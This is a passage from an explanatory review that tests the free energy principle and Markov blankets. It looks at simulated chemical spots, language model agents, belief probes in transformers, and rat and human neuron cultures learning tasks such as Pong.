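A thicker boundary did screen off the spot. When Pearson included a band of the surrounding chemicals about one spot radius wide, the dependence between the spot and everything beyond the band fell from 0.173 nats to at most 0.005. But discs of the same size placed in the gaps between spots also passed this test, and with a thinner band (16 pixels instead of 24). The screening therefore comes from short-range chemistry in general and can't be used to identify the spots as things.

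Pearson also fitted a generative model to the spots and computed their variational free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose before a spot split and fell afterwards, as one might expect if the spot were managing its surprisal. But nothing in the simulation's equations performs inference, and the free energy curve almost matched the curve for a simple measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average profile (correlation 0.93). A free energy curve with the expected shape is therefore poor evidence that a system performs inference.

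Pearson does not claim that the spots have no blanket. He tested only a few candidate boundaries at one chemical setting, and his simulation has no randomness, whereas Friston's derivation assumes random fluctuations. He also used averages instead of full states, but this matters less because averaging over fixed regions can hide a dependence but can't create one. The most serious limit is that he compared the inside and outside at single instants, while defenders now define blankets over paths. The single-instant version of the claim could fail, and it did, at least for thin boundaries. But the path version could hardly have failed here, because the history of the concentrations around a spot's edge, together with the spot's starting state, determines everything that happens inside it.

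### Two meanings of "blanket", and a way to find one

Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2022. As Pearson summarises it, the literature on the free energy principle conflates two kinds of Markov blanket. The original kind, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a probability distribution. Friston's kind is supposed to be a boundary that also constrains how influences flow between a thing and its surroundings. The first does not imply the second. In a simple model where tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, today's weather is a Markov blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's, but it is not a boundary around any object.

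The path definition partly meets this objection. If nothing inside directly influences anything outside, or the reverse, and the disturbances are independent, then the two sets of paths are independent given the path of the boundary. But we can't infer those conditions from the independence of the paths, and statistical independence still doesn't establish a physical boundary. Beck and Ramstead concede that a blanket merely indicates one possible way to divide a system in two.

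Most work on the theory assumes a boundary and places it by hand, usually around fixed components, which does not work for a flame or an animal that replaces its matter. Their algorithm instead starts from recordings of many small elements and labels each one as object, boundary or environment. It fits a simple set of equations to the three groups, allowing no direct link between object and environment. It then alternates between using the equations to improve the labels and using the labels to improve the equations, favouring divisions that make the whole system simple to describe. Because the labels can change over time, the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse. It also correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system.

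An engineer could run a similar algorithm on recordings from an artificial agent. But the algorithm assumes that a blanket exists and looks for the best one, so its output would count as evidence of a blanket only if the resulting model performed better than one that allowed direct links between internal and external states. The algorithm also couldn't detect planning, because Beck and Ramstead treat two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever is inside. By that standard, a planner and a lookup table that gave the same answers would be the same type of object.

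### The language model's trivial blanket

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and carries out the commands the model writes. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes this cycle formally. One function turns the interaction history into text that fits the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. The model then produces tokens (words or pieces of words), and a parser extracts the command to execute.

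The obvious blanket is the complete record of tokens the model has read and written. The internal states are its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, and the external states are the users, files and websites it deals with. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the independence condition holds exactly, because the weights and tokens together determine the activations, and a quantity with only one possible value is independent of everything else. Most models choose each new token partly at random, but this doesn't affect the independence, because the record includes the token chosen.

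A spelling checker would pass for the same reason, and so would the same language model with its weights scrambled. Half a language model would pass too, because the activations in a middle layer, taken at every position in the text, determine the activations in all later layers, which makes the middle layer a perfect blanket. The theory allows for many blankets. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes living systems as having nested boundaries, in which blanketed parts assemble into a whole with a blanket of its own. But if every layer qualifies, we can't use independence to identify which of these systems is the agent.

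This triviality extends beyond language models. For particles that hardly fluctuate, Friston and colleagues need only determinism to show that actions and internal states are independent of the outside world, given the senses. If the senses fully determine what the particle does, the outside world has no further effect. Their definition of a particle also requires its internal paths to encode a probability distribution over external paths. A program that ignored its input would satisfy the independence condition but fail this requirement. The requirement is unusually easy to test in an artificial network. Friston and colleagues write that internal states are unmeasurable by construction, since an observer has access only to the blanket, but an engineer can copy a network's activations without disturbing it.

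A boundary test can fail only if it uses less than the full record, because determinism guarantees success once the record covers everything in the context window. Suppose an agent is repairing a server. An experimenter could take only its latest message and latest command as the proposed blanket, and estimate how much the activations still reveal about the server's condition once those are known. The activations would probably reveal a good deal, because the model can still read earlier messages. The experimenter could then lengthen the record step by step, as Pearson widened his band, to find how much history is needed to screen the activations from the server.

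Such a test would need a control like Pearson's empty discs. The experimenter could repeat it with scrambled weights, or with a boundary drawn through an arbitrary set of components. If the screening were just as good in these cases, it would come from the architecture and not from anything the trained agent does. Alternatively, the experimenter could give a detection algorithm unlabelled recordings of the activations, the text, the files and the surrounding software, and see whether it put the boundary in the same place on every task.

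### Where does the agent end?

Engineers disagree about where to draw the boundary around a language model agent. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on a family of models, places it at the model's generation interface, so everything that processes the model's output belongs to the environment, including the software that trims its context and passes work to other models. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot modify, which puts prompts and working memory inside the agent.

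Suppose an agent writes itself a note and reads it an hour later. Under MiniMax's definition, it has acted on its environment and then observed the result. Under the survey's definition, it has changed its own internal state. If its plan exists only in the note, whether the agent has a plan inside it depends on which boundary we choose. The survey's criterion also leads to odd results. It would make a company's software part of any coding agent that can edit it, even though gravel is not part of a fish that can move it.

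Whether a language model is a strange particle also depends on where the boundary is drawn. If its actions are the commands that the surrounding software executes, the model can only infer from the text that comes back whether a command was run, blocked or altered. Its actions are then hidden from it, and it could be strange. If its actions are the tokens it writes, they go straight back into its own input. Each token is then both an action and a sensation, and the theory's division of states into four groups no longer holds. The theory may be able to accommodate the random choice of tokens. Friston and colleagues note that an analyst can sometimes treat fluctuations as fast external states, which here would move the random number generator into the environment. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks infer their own actions.

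### Frozen weights and fresh sessions

The path version of the theory requires only that the rules governing the system's motion stay the same over the period in question. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so it meets this condition better than a brain that is always learning. However, Friston's equations describe continuous motion with smooth random fluctuations, while a language model moves from token to token in discrete steps. It may be possible to close this technical gap. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines a process with an explicit boundary for agents that are part of a larger computation, and compares that boundary to a Markov blanket.

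Sessions are harder to reconcile with the steady state that the older version of the theory requires, in which overall statistics do not change over time. A session begins with little or no history, and its record of tokens only grows. An analyst could pool thousands of sessions, each starting afresh, and might well find stable statistics. But the system would return to its usual states because an operator starts each session, not because of anything the agent does. An agent that depends on these resets is less like Friston's drop of oil, which holds together in water, than like his drop of ink, which disperses.

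The path version avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the system to settle into a stable set of states, so it can describe a single session from start to finish. Dropping that requirement also removes much of the original link between gathering evidence and continuing to exist.

### Does the hardware matter?

The boundaries proposed so far have all been in software. Wiese and Friston (2021) distinguished systems that merely simulate conscious beings from systems that are conscious, and Wiese has since developed this into an argument about hardware. In a living thing, internal states interact directly with the blanket, and the blanket interacts directly with the outside. A conventional computer keeps its memory separate from its processor. If it simulates a creature, the numbers that represent the creature's internal states, senses and surroundings are all stored in memory and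 can affect one another only through the processor. The arrows in the theory's diagram therefore do not match the causal connections in the machine.

Wiese illustrates the difference with an amputation. A surgeon could in principle remove a brain made of silicon neurons from its surroundings and connect it to a robot body without changing its internal structure. Nobody could cut a simulated brain out of a conventional computer this way, because no separate part of the hardware corresponds to it. Copying the program to a robot would leave the original hardware behind. Wiese acknowledges that some people will think copying the program is good enough, and has no decisive argument against them.

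The argument is about consciousness, and Wiese presents matching causal flow only as a plausible necessary condition for it. The argument bears less directly on agency. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a statistical blanket from a physical boundary. Wiese's argument gives a reason to doubt that a language model's blanket is a physical boundary, but it does not show that the model lacks a statistical blanket, because routing every influence through a processor leaves the relevant probabilities unchanged. Unlike Wiese's simulated creature, language model agents deal with files and people outside the program, so the mismatch affects only their internal and blanket states.

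Computers that do not separate memory from processing might satisfy Wiese's condition. The same network could then satisfy the condition on one machine but not on another while producing exactly the same text, and an experimenter would have to check the hardware design to know which machine satisfied it.

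## How can free energy be measured in a deep network?

The choice of boundary determines what counts as an agent's input. To calculate the free energy of that input, an experimenter also needs a generative model and a belief about hidden causes. Engineers who build an active inference agent specify the form of both in its code. A trained network has only weights and activations, so the experimenter has to work out which of these, if any, amount to a model or a belief.

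### Whose model?

Suppose a robot's thermometer keeps reading 20 degrees. If the robot's model of the temperature is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the surprisal of a reading x is

½ ln(2πs²) + (x − m)² / 2s²

If the model has a standard deviation of 1, each reading of 20 has a surprisal of 0.92 nats when the model's mean is 20 and 145.4 nats when it is 37, even though the robot and its surroundings are the same. Strictly, the probability in the formula is conditional on the agent's model, and Buckley and colleagues leave the model out of their notation only because including it would be unwieldy. Experimenters therefore need to state the model for a surprisal figure to mean anything.

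In the traffic simulation in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) have a supervising program score a car's driving policy by its expected free energy, deliberately using stakeholders' preferences rather than any the car has. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but a low score would show only that the car drives as the stakeholders would like, not that it minimises free energy. They also describe two versions of the score, one that rewards a policy for the information it would bring and one that penalises it for that information, so people who agree on the model can still get different scores.

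To learn about the agent itself, an experimenter has to use a model that the agent has. Researchers have tried to recover such a model from the activity of living neurons. In an artificial network, an experimenter can look for one in the network's predictions and activations.

### Units and tokens

Another problem with the thermometer example is that surprisal depends on the unit of measurement. If the robot records the same temperature in tenths of a degree, the reading becomes 200, the standard deviation becomes 10 and the surprisal rises from 0.92 to 3.22 nats. In units of ten degrees, it falls to −1.38 nats. This happens because a continuous reading has a probability density, meaning a probability per unit, so smaller units give a smaller density. Buckley and colleagues describe free energy as non-negative, which is true for discrete probabilities but not for continuous quantities. Each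 tenfold change of units shifts surprisal by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for every input channel, which comes to about 23,000 nats for a camera with 10,000 pixels.

Comparisons mostly avoid the dependence on units. The surprisal under the model with mean 37 is 144.5 nats higher than under the model with mean 20, whatever the units. The divergence between the agent's belief and the exact belief, which is the part of free energy that reflects the quality of inference, doesn't depend on units either. Comparing two moments is riskier. If an engineer replaces a reading with its logarithm, surprisal shifts by an amount that depends on the reading, so the shift no longer cancels between a warm moment and a cold one. Another remedy is to use the sensor's real resolution. If the thermometer reports only whole degrees, a reading of 20 has an ordinary probability of 0.383 and a surprisal of 0.96 nats in any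 units, although a finer thermometer would give a higher surprisal.

Language models read discrete tokens, so there are no units to choose. But models divide text differently. One may read "thermometer" as a single token and another as four, which makes their average surprisal per token hard to compare. Dividing each model's total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text solves this.

### When free energy is just prediction loss

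A plain next-token predictor outputs a probability for the next token but does not output a belief about any hidden cause. Free energy is surprisal plus the error in such a belief, so for this model it equals surprisal. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, the free energy is 1.39 nats. The average free energy over a large body of text is the loss that pre-training reduces.

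A pre-trained language model therefore minimises free energy, but this only restates how its developers trained it. The same is true of a table fitted to reduce the same loss by predicting each word from the one before it.

Something similar can happen even when an agent does have explicit hidden states. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to steer round a racetrack and calculated free energy as the negative log probability that an agent had given to its next observation. This leaves out the error in the agent's belief about hidden states, except where that error spoils its predictions. (The agents' free energy turned out to say little about how well they avoided the walls.)

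Langer and colleagues also looked for a substitute that would be easier to calculate. One candidate compared how often each observation occurred with how often the agent's model expected it overall. This divergence rose as free energy fell when measured in one direction, and fell slightly with free energy when measured in the other. This is because matching overall frequencies is a different task from predicting the next observation. If a light alternates between on and off, an agent that always predicts 50% matches the frequencies perfectly but has a surprise of 0.69 nats at every observation, while an agent that has learned the alternation has none. The best substitute was the entropy, or spread, of the agent's own model, which is calculated without using the agent's actual observations. Entropy may work on a racetrack, but it can't be a general measure of free energy, because a confident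 agent with false expectations would also have low entropy.

### World models and the part that acts

Some networks have explicit hidden variables. A variational autoencoder, for example, has an encoder, which maps an input to a probability distribution over hidden variables, and a decoder, which gives the probability of the input for each setting of those variables. The decoder and a prior over the hidden variables together form a generative model in Friston's sense, and the training loss is variational free energy.

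In a small model, the loss can be split exactly into surprisal and the error in the encoder's belief. Suppose the hidden variable has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input equals the hidden variable plus noise with standard deviation 1. An input of 2 then has a surprisal of 2.27 nats, and the exact belief about the hidden variable has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. If the encoder gives the right mean but a standard deviation of 1, free energy is 2.42 nats. The extra 0.15 nats arises because the encoder's standard deviation is too large. In a large network nobody can calculate the surprisal exactly, so an engineer knows the total but has to estimate how much of it is error, usually by drawing many samples from the encoder.

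Many agents use a network of this kind as a world model, which predicts how hidden variables and inputs will change after each action. In a common design, a separate network called the policy learns which actions earn the most reward in the predicted futures. The free energy is calculated for the world model. If an engineer replaced the policy with random actions, the world model might still predict its inputs just as well. Low free energy in such an agent is therefore evidence about its perception, but little evidence of why it acts.

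Low free energy doesn't guarantee that an agent's beliefs are right. Suppose the fish that can sense only whether water is cold has a model with the two depths swapped, so that cold has probability 0.8 in the shallows and 0.2 in the deep. When it feels cold, it concludes that it is probably in the shallows, and its free energy is 0.693 nats, the same as for a fish with the correct model. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) reports this problem in a predictive coding network that tracked a moving object from scrambled observations. The network's estimates followed the object closely when it had to learn the rules of motion, but when it had to learn how observations relate to the object's position, its loss quickly fell to a minimum while its estimates drifted far from the truth. Experimenters therefore have to check an agent's beliefs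 against the world to know whether they are accurate.

One way to connect beliefs to action is to build the connection into the network's design. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque memory of a recurrent network with a best estimate and an uncertainty, and the part that chooses actions takes both as direct input. An experimenter therefore knows where to look for the belief, but would still need to compare it with the exact belief to show that the quantity called uncertainty actually measures it.

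### Finding beliefs in activations

Most trained networks have no component labelled as a belief, so researchers look for one in the activations. They first need to know what the belief should be. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the belief depends on all past observations and actions. For a pure predictor, it depends only on past observations.

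If a source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats, an observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each step a probability of one third. After seeing a 0 followed by a 1, the observer knows that the random bit is next. After a 1 followed by a 0, the source is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the source's position in the cycle differ. As a result, the token after next must be 0 in the first case, while in the second it is 1 with probability 0.75.

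*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this source to explain its method. The researchers then trained small transformers on more complicated sources. They calculated the exact belief after each sequence and fitted a linear regression, called a probe, from the network's activations to those beliefs. For a source with three hidden states, the exact beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Using the probe, the researchers found a flat plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations where almost the same fractal appeared. This fractal emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

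Their other main source emits two random bits followed by a bit that depends on both, so many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs decoded from the network matched distances between exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation that a regression accounts for). For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The researchers had to combine activations from every layer to find these beliefs, because the last layer alone didn't contain them. So the network had kept information about later tokens, even though it was trained only to predict the next one.

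With a known source and a decoded belief, one could calculate the missing term in free energy, which is the divergence between the decoded belief and the exact one. R² is a poor substitute for that divergence, and a linear probe can return values below 0 or above 1, which aren't probabilities. The experimenters fit the probe to the exact beliefs, so a good match partly reflects the fitting. Tests on new data and shuffled controls are therefore essential.

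The divergence is probably above zero. An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, but attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier tokens, processes them in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention carries out a partial version of the Bayesian update. From the constraint of parallel processing, they could predict in detail the resulting patterns in the transformer's representations.

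Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found another approximation. They trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden sources. A belief about every combination of hidden states needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 10, and the trained networks used about 10. Separate beliefs lose no information if the sources are independent given the tokens. When the researchers removed that independence, the networks still began with separate beliefs, though this made them less accurate, and only slowly added dimensions.

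Variational methods in statistics often make the same simplification, and the free energy it adds is easy to calculate. Suppose pike prefer deep water, so that "deep with a pike" and "shallow without one" each have probability 0.4, while the other two combinations have 0.1 each. A fish that keeps separate beliefs about depth and pike assigns 0.5 to deep water and 0.5 to a pike being present, and therefore 0.25 to every combination. This adds 0.223 nats to its free energy.

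All these networks learned from artificial data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, most designed for the study. Probes recovered the exact beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the activations over the last ten tokens to encode a different belief, the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Encoding a random belief had no such effect.

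The intervention makes this the strongest evidence so far that a general-purpose language model uses something like a belief. However, a belief determines the next-token prediction, so editing the belief also changes that prediction, and the effect could come solely from the part of the belief that encodes the next token. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. They also selected sources that the models could learn to predict well.

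The evidence is much weaker in ordinary language, where nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden variable to text by nudging a language model's activations in one of eight directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the current direction changed over time by moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text, and a probe recovered the exact belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. For a control network, trained on text where the direction jumped at random, the R² was 0.41. Most of what the probe recovered was therefore evidence from recent words, and only the 0.08 difference suggests that the network had learned how the hidden variable moves.

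Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a 9-billion-parameter model without knowing its hidden states. Of 13 candidate groups of features, five predicted the next token better as a mixture than through their best single feature. Only one of those five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, and he calls the results preliminary. Steering may also need better tools, because *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' beliefs about numerical data lie on curved surfaces, so pushing activations in a straight line can take them off the surface.

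### From belief to action

An agent might have an accurate belief and ignore it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues devised a measure of this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the agent took, both calculated from the agent's belief. Suppose a fish believes that food worth 1 is on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. If it swims right, its gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it knew where the food was, it could expect 1 instead of 0.7. Okcu and colleagues count this difference of 0.3 separately, as the value of perfect information.

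They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, in a maze drawn in text, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 decisions, they used probes to decode the model's beliefs about the agent's position, the key and the door. They inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose. For comparison, they forced it to choose a move without reasoning first.

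| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread (entropy) of decoded belief | 1.49 | 2.09 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though the beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the beliefs.

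The prompt shows the whole maze, including the agent's position, so an ideal reader would have no uncertainty. The spread may therefore reflect information the probes failed to extract rather than uncertainty in the model. The inferred values are also unreliable. In new situations, they predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. A gap calculated from poor estimates of what an agent values could be large even if the agent acts sensibly.

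The study's interventions don't depend on those estimates. When the researchers gave the model a stretch of reasoning from a different decision, it usually preferred the move that went with that reasoning. Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers could decode how settled the model was on a move from activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced it only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations entirely worked in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues don't claim that the model ignores the information, since other edits might work. But a probe's success in decoding information doesn't establish that the information controls the action.

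In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have agents write down which answers are still possible before each action, instead of using probes. The agents have to find a hidden object, for example by lifting cups one at a time. The rules are built into the simulator, so it can calculate exactly what the evidence supports. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent had just listed several possible answers, untrained models still committed to one on 3 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task. Training the models with a reward for acting in line with the simulator's calculation reduced the figure to between 0.1 and 2.2%.

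Training did not consistently make the agents' written beliefs more accurate, so a belief's accuracy and its link to action can change separately. That link doesn't prove that the written belief causes the action, since both might depend on the same evidence. An experimenter could test this by changing the written belief while keeping the evidence the same.

### Learning, inference and action at different speeds

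Free energy can fall because an agent updates its beliefs, improves its model or changes its surroundings, and these happen at different speeds. In a brain, neural activity changes in milliseconds and synapses usually change more slowly. In a language model, activations change with every token and weights change only in training, so a fall in surprisal during an ordinary session can't come from weight changes.

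Surprisal can still fall a great deal while the weights stay fixed. In the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, which left the weights unchanged, the models' prediction error dropped sharply over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. An observer of an unfamiliar source has to work out both what kind of source it is and what state it is currently in. Balcells and colleagues suspect that the models do both at first and mainly track the state after the error levels off, though the error curve alone can't show this. Friston's theory would count working out the kind of source as learning, but here it takes place entirely in the activations. An experimenter who treats weights as the model and activations as the belief would therefore misclassify it.

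When an agent acts, its free energy may also fall because its inputs have become easier to predict. One check is to give a fresh copy of the agent the inputs from the later part of a session. If the copy predicts them as well as the original did, the inputs have become easier, but if it does much worse, the original had learned something from the earlier part.

Designers of active inference agents face a related problem. When Langer and colleagues let their racetrack agents learn every part of the model at once, the agents ended up repeating a single turn, and their hidden states no longer carried any information about their observations. The researchers made the task easier by estimating the link between hidden states and observations from samples. They suggest that updating the parts of the model at different intervals might also work.

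The choice of measure depends on which claim an experiment is meant to test:

| Measure | What it needs | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of inputs | A stated model and fixed units or tokens | Inputs are predictable under that model |
| Free energy of a world model | Explicit hidden variables, an encoder and a decoder | The world model performs approximate inference |
| Divergence of decoded beliefs from exact ones | A known source, a probe and shuffled controls | The network's beliefs are close to Bayesian |
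| Effect of editing a belief | A way to change the belief, and random edits for comparison | The belief affects predictions or actions |
| Belief–action gap | A belief and a reliable estimate of the agent's values | Actions follow from beliefs |
| Expected free energy of possible actions | Fixed preferences and the agent's own predictions of what each action would lead to | The agent chooses by looking ahead |

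## How has the theory been tested on living neurons, and would the method carry over?

The clearest attempt to predict learning quantitatively from free energy used rat neurons in a dish. The researchers had to infer a generative model from recordings because nobody had written one into the neurons, and anyone studying a trained artificial network has to do the same. Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* that separated neurons connect themselves into a working network, which experimenters can record from and interfere with in ways that a living brain doesn't allow. But a culture lacks a brain's architecture and normal sensory input, so results from a dish may not hold in an animal.

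### Unmixing two sources

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) placed half a million cells from the brains of rat embryos on a grid of 64 electrodes. Every second, each of two hidden sources was on or off at random. Thirty-two of the electrodes turned the sources into electrical pulses. Each of the first 16 copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25, and the other 16 had these probabilities reversed. The neurons received only this mixture, so separating the sources was like telling two voices apart at a party.

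Each session had 256 seconds of stimulation and about four minutes of rest, and training ran for 100 sessions, or roughly 14 hours. The researchers counted the spikes fired between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse, because earlier spikes mostly come from the pulse itself. Over the sessions, neurons near some electrodes came to respond to source 1 and neurons near others to source 2. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing synapses weakened this effect, so the cultures probably learned by changing their connections.

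In 2018, Isomura and Friston analysed 23 cultures with this task (*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*). They assumed a generative model, simulated an ideal learner, and used the simulation's parameters to calculate the free energy of the neurons' responses. This method could show that the responses were compatible with the theory, but it didn't predict them. The 2023 study instead derived the model from the neurons' activity and used it to forecast the rest of training.

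### From activity to free energy

The derivation starts with an ordinary equation for neural activity. Let x be the average response of the neurons that prefer one source, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let o be the 32 inputs. Then

dx/dt ∝ −ln[x / (1 − x)] + Wo + h

where W holds the connection strengths and h sets how easily the neurons fire. The researchers then looked for a cost that falls as x follows this equation, which they could find by integrating the right-hand side. The result has the same form, term by term, as the free energy of an observer who infers two hidden sources from 32 inputs. Activity plays the part of the observer's belief that a source is on, and connection strengths play the part of its beliefs about how the sources drive the electrodes. The firing threshold plays the part of the prior, which the researchers estimated from the average response. Neurons with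 an average response of 0.5 have a prior of 0.5.

The same cost gives a rule for learning if connections change in whatever direction lowers it. Each connection then settles at a value that depends on how often its electrode delivers a pulse when the neurons are active and how often it does when they are not. Suppose a group of neurons detects source 1 perfectly. When source 1 is on, an electrode in the first half delivers a pulse with probability 1 if source 2 is also on and 0.75 if it is off, for an average of 0.875. When source 1 is off, the average is 0.125. The connection settles at the difference between the log odds of these two averages, which is 3.89. For an electrode in the other half, the averages are 0.625 and 0.375, and the connection settles at 1.02.

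To make a forecast, Isomura and colleagues estimated the threshold and the starting connections from the first 10 sessions. They then alternated between calculating responses from connections and connections from responses, up to session 100, without using any more recordings. In 30 experiments on 21 cultures, the error in connection strengths stayed under 4%, and the forecast accounted for more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100.

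### How good was the forecast?

The 4% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Isomura and colleagues didn't measure the connections. They computed them from recorded responses, using the same learning rule that produced the forecast. The "observed" connections are therefore a summary of the responses, and their match with the forecast isn't a separate success.

The figure also needs a baseline. To calculate the error, Isomura and colleagues converted every connection to a probability, then divided the squared difference between forecast and estimate by the squared size of the estimate. Guessing 0.5 for every probability, as though the culture had learned nothing, would give an error of 24% if the culture had become a perfect detector, and 3.4% if it had become only a third as selective. The researchers also found a strong correlation between forecast and estimated connections. This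 is better evidence because a constant guess can't produce a correlation, although assuming that the connections stay as they were in session 10 might.

The way they separated the fitting data from the test data has two weaknesses. They assigned electrodes to source 1 or source 2 using averages over all 100 sessions, including the 90 they were forecasting. Every session also repeated the same 256-second sequence of pulses, so they had to forecast how responses to familiar input would change with learning, which is not trivial, but not how neurons would respond to new stimuli.

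The largest gap is that the main text fits no rival learning rule to the recordings, which a real test needs. The paper argues, based on earlier theoretical work, that a simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, can't separate mixed sources. But it also says that such a rule would correspond to Bayesian learning with a badly biased prior. So if the simple rule had predicted the cultures better, the researchers would have had to give up their model of these cultures but could still have described the cultures as minimising free energy.

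The drug experiments are a stronger test of the theory. If the firing threshold encodes the prior, then making neurons more excitable should act like an expectation that the sources are usually on, and making them less excitable should act like an expectation that they are usually off. In simulations, priors of 0.8 and 0.2 both disrupted learning, while a prior of 0.5 did not. Bicuculline, which raises excitability, and diazepam, which lowers it, both made the cultures less selective. This agrees with the theory, but most accounts of learning would also predict that a network that fires too much or too little learns badly. The researchers also varied how the sources were mixed, and free energy fell faster when the sources were unmixed and so easier to tell apart.

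*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) applied the same analysis to cultures, and free energy again fell across sessions. The study calculates free energy as Bayesian surprise (how far beliefs move from the prior) minus accuracy. Both rose, but accuracy rose more. A researcher who tracked only Bayesian surprise might have concluded that the cultures were getting worse at inference.

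None of this concerns agency, because the cultures could not affect the sources. The model also has no rule for how one state leads to the next, because each source switched on or off regardless of its earlier states. A network with temporal depth could have predicted what came next only by memorising the repeated sequence.

### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of mouse and human neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong so that the cultures could act. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the electrodes delivered a predictable burst lasting a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered unpredictable pulses for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to minimise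 surprise, they should learn to avoid misses.

Rallies were longer in the last fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five. None of the controls showed this improvement. They included dishes with no cells, a paddle driven by random noise, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and kidney cells, which are electrically inactive. Human neurons began worse than most of the controls, so some of their gain was catching up, but both kinds of neuron ended with longer rallies than the main control groups. The improvement did not reliably last from one session to the next.

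In a further experiment, some cultures got silence after a miss instead of unpredictable pulses, and others got no feedback, with the ball bouncing and play continuing. Only the cultures that got unpredictable pulses improved significantly over time. Those that got silence still outperformed those that got no feedback, which Kagan and colleagues attribute to the random restart of the ball.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of predictability, because the signals for a hit and a miss also differed in frequency and duration. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the predictable bursts may stabilise connections while the unpredictable pulses disrupt them. They see this as a possible mechanism for active inference, but it could work equally well if surprise played no role. A better control would follow each miss with four seconds of one fixed pattern and restart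 the ball in the same direction every time. If the cultures still learned, unpredictability would not be the reason.

The study's measure of free energy was also indirect. The researchers had no generative model, so they used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable pulses, as they had predicted. But it rose even more after silence, although the neurons learned less from silence than from the pulses. Kagan and colleagues point out that the entropy of a culture's activity need not match the entropy of its input, and they call the results supportive but "not conclusive".

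Friston and colleagues later argued that reinforcement learning can't explain the result, because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle implies that a culture should find surprise aversive. Active inference deserves credit for suggesting unpredictable pulses as a penalty in advance. But a reinforcement learning theorist could treat those pulses as a punishment and fit the same behaviour.

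No one measured how far ahead the cultures looked, either. According to a caption to one of the study's videos, the paddle often moves to where the ball will arrive before the ball has rebounded. This could be planning, but a learned reflex that responds to the ball's direction would look the same.

### The dispute over "sentience"

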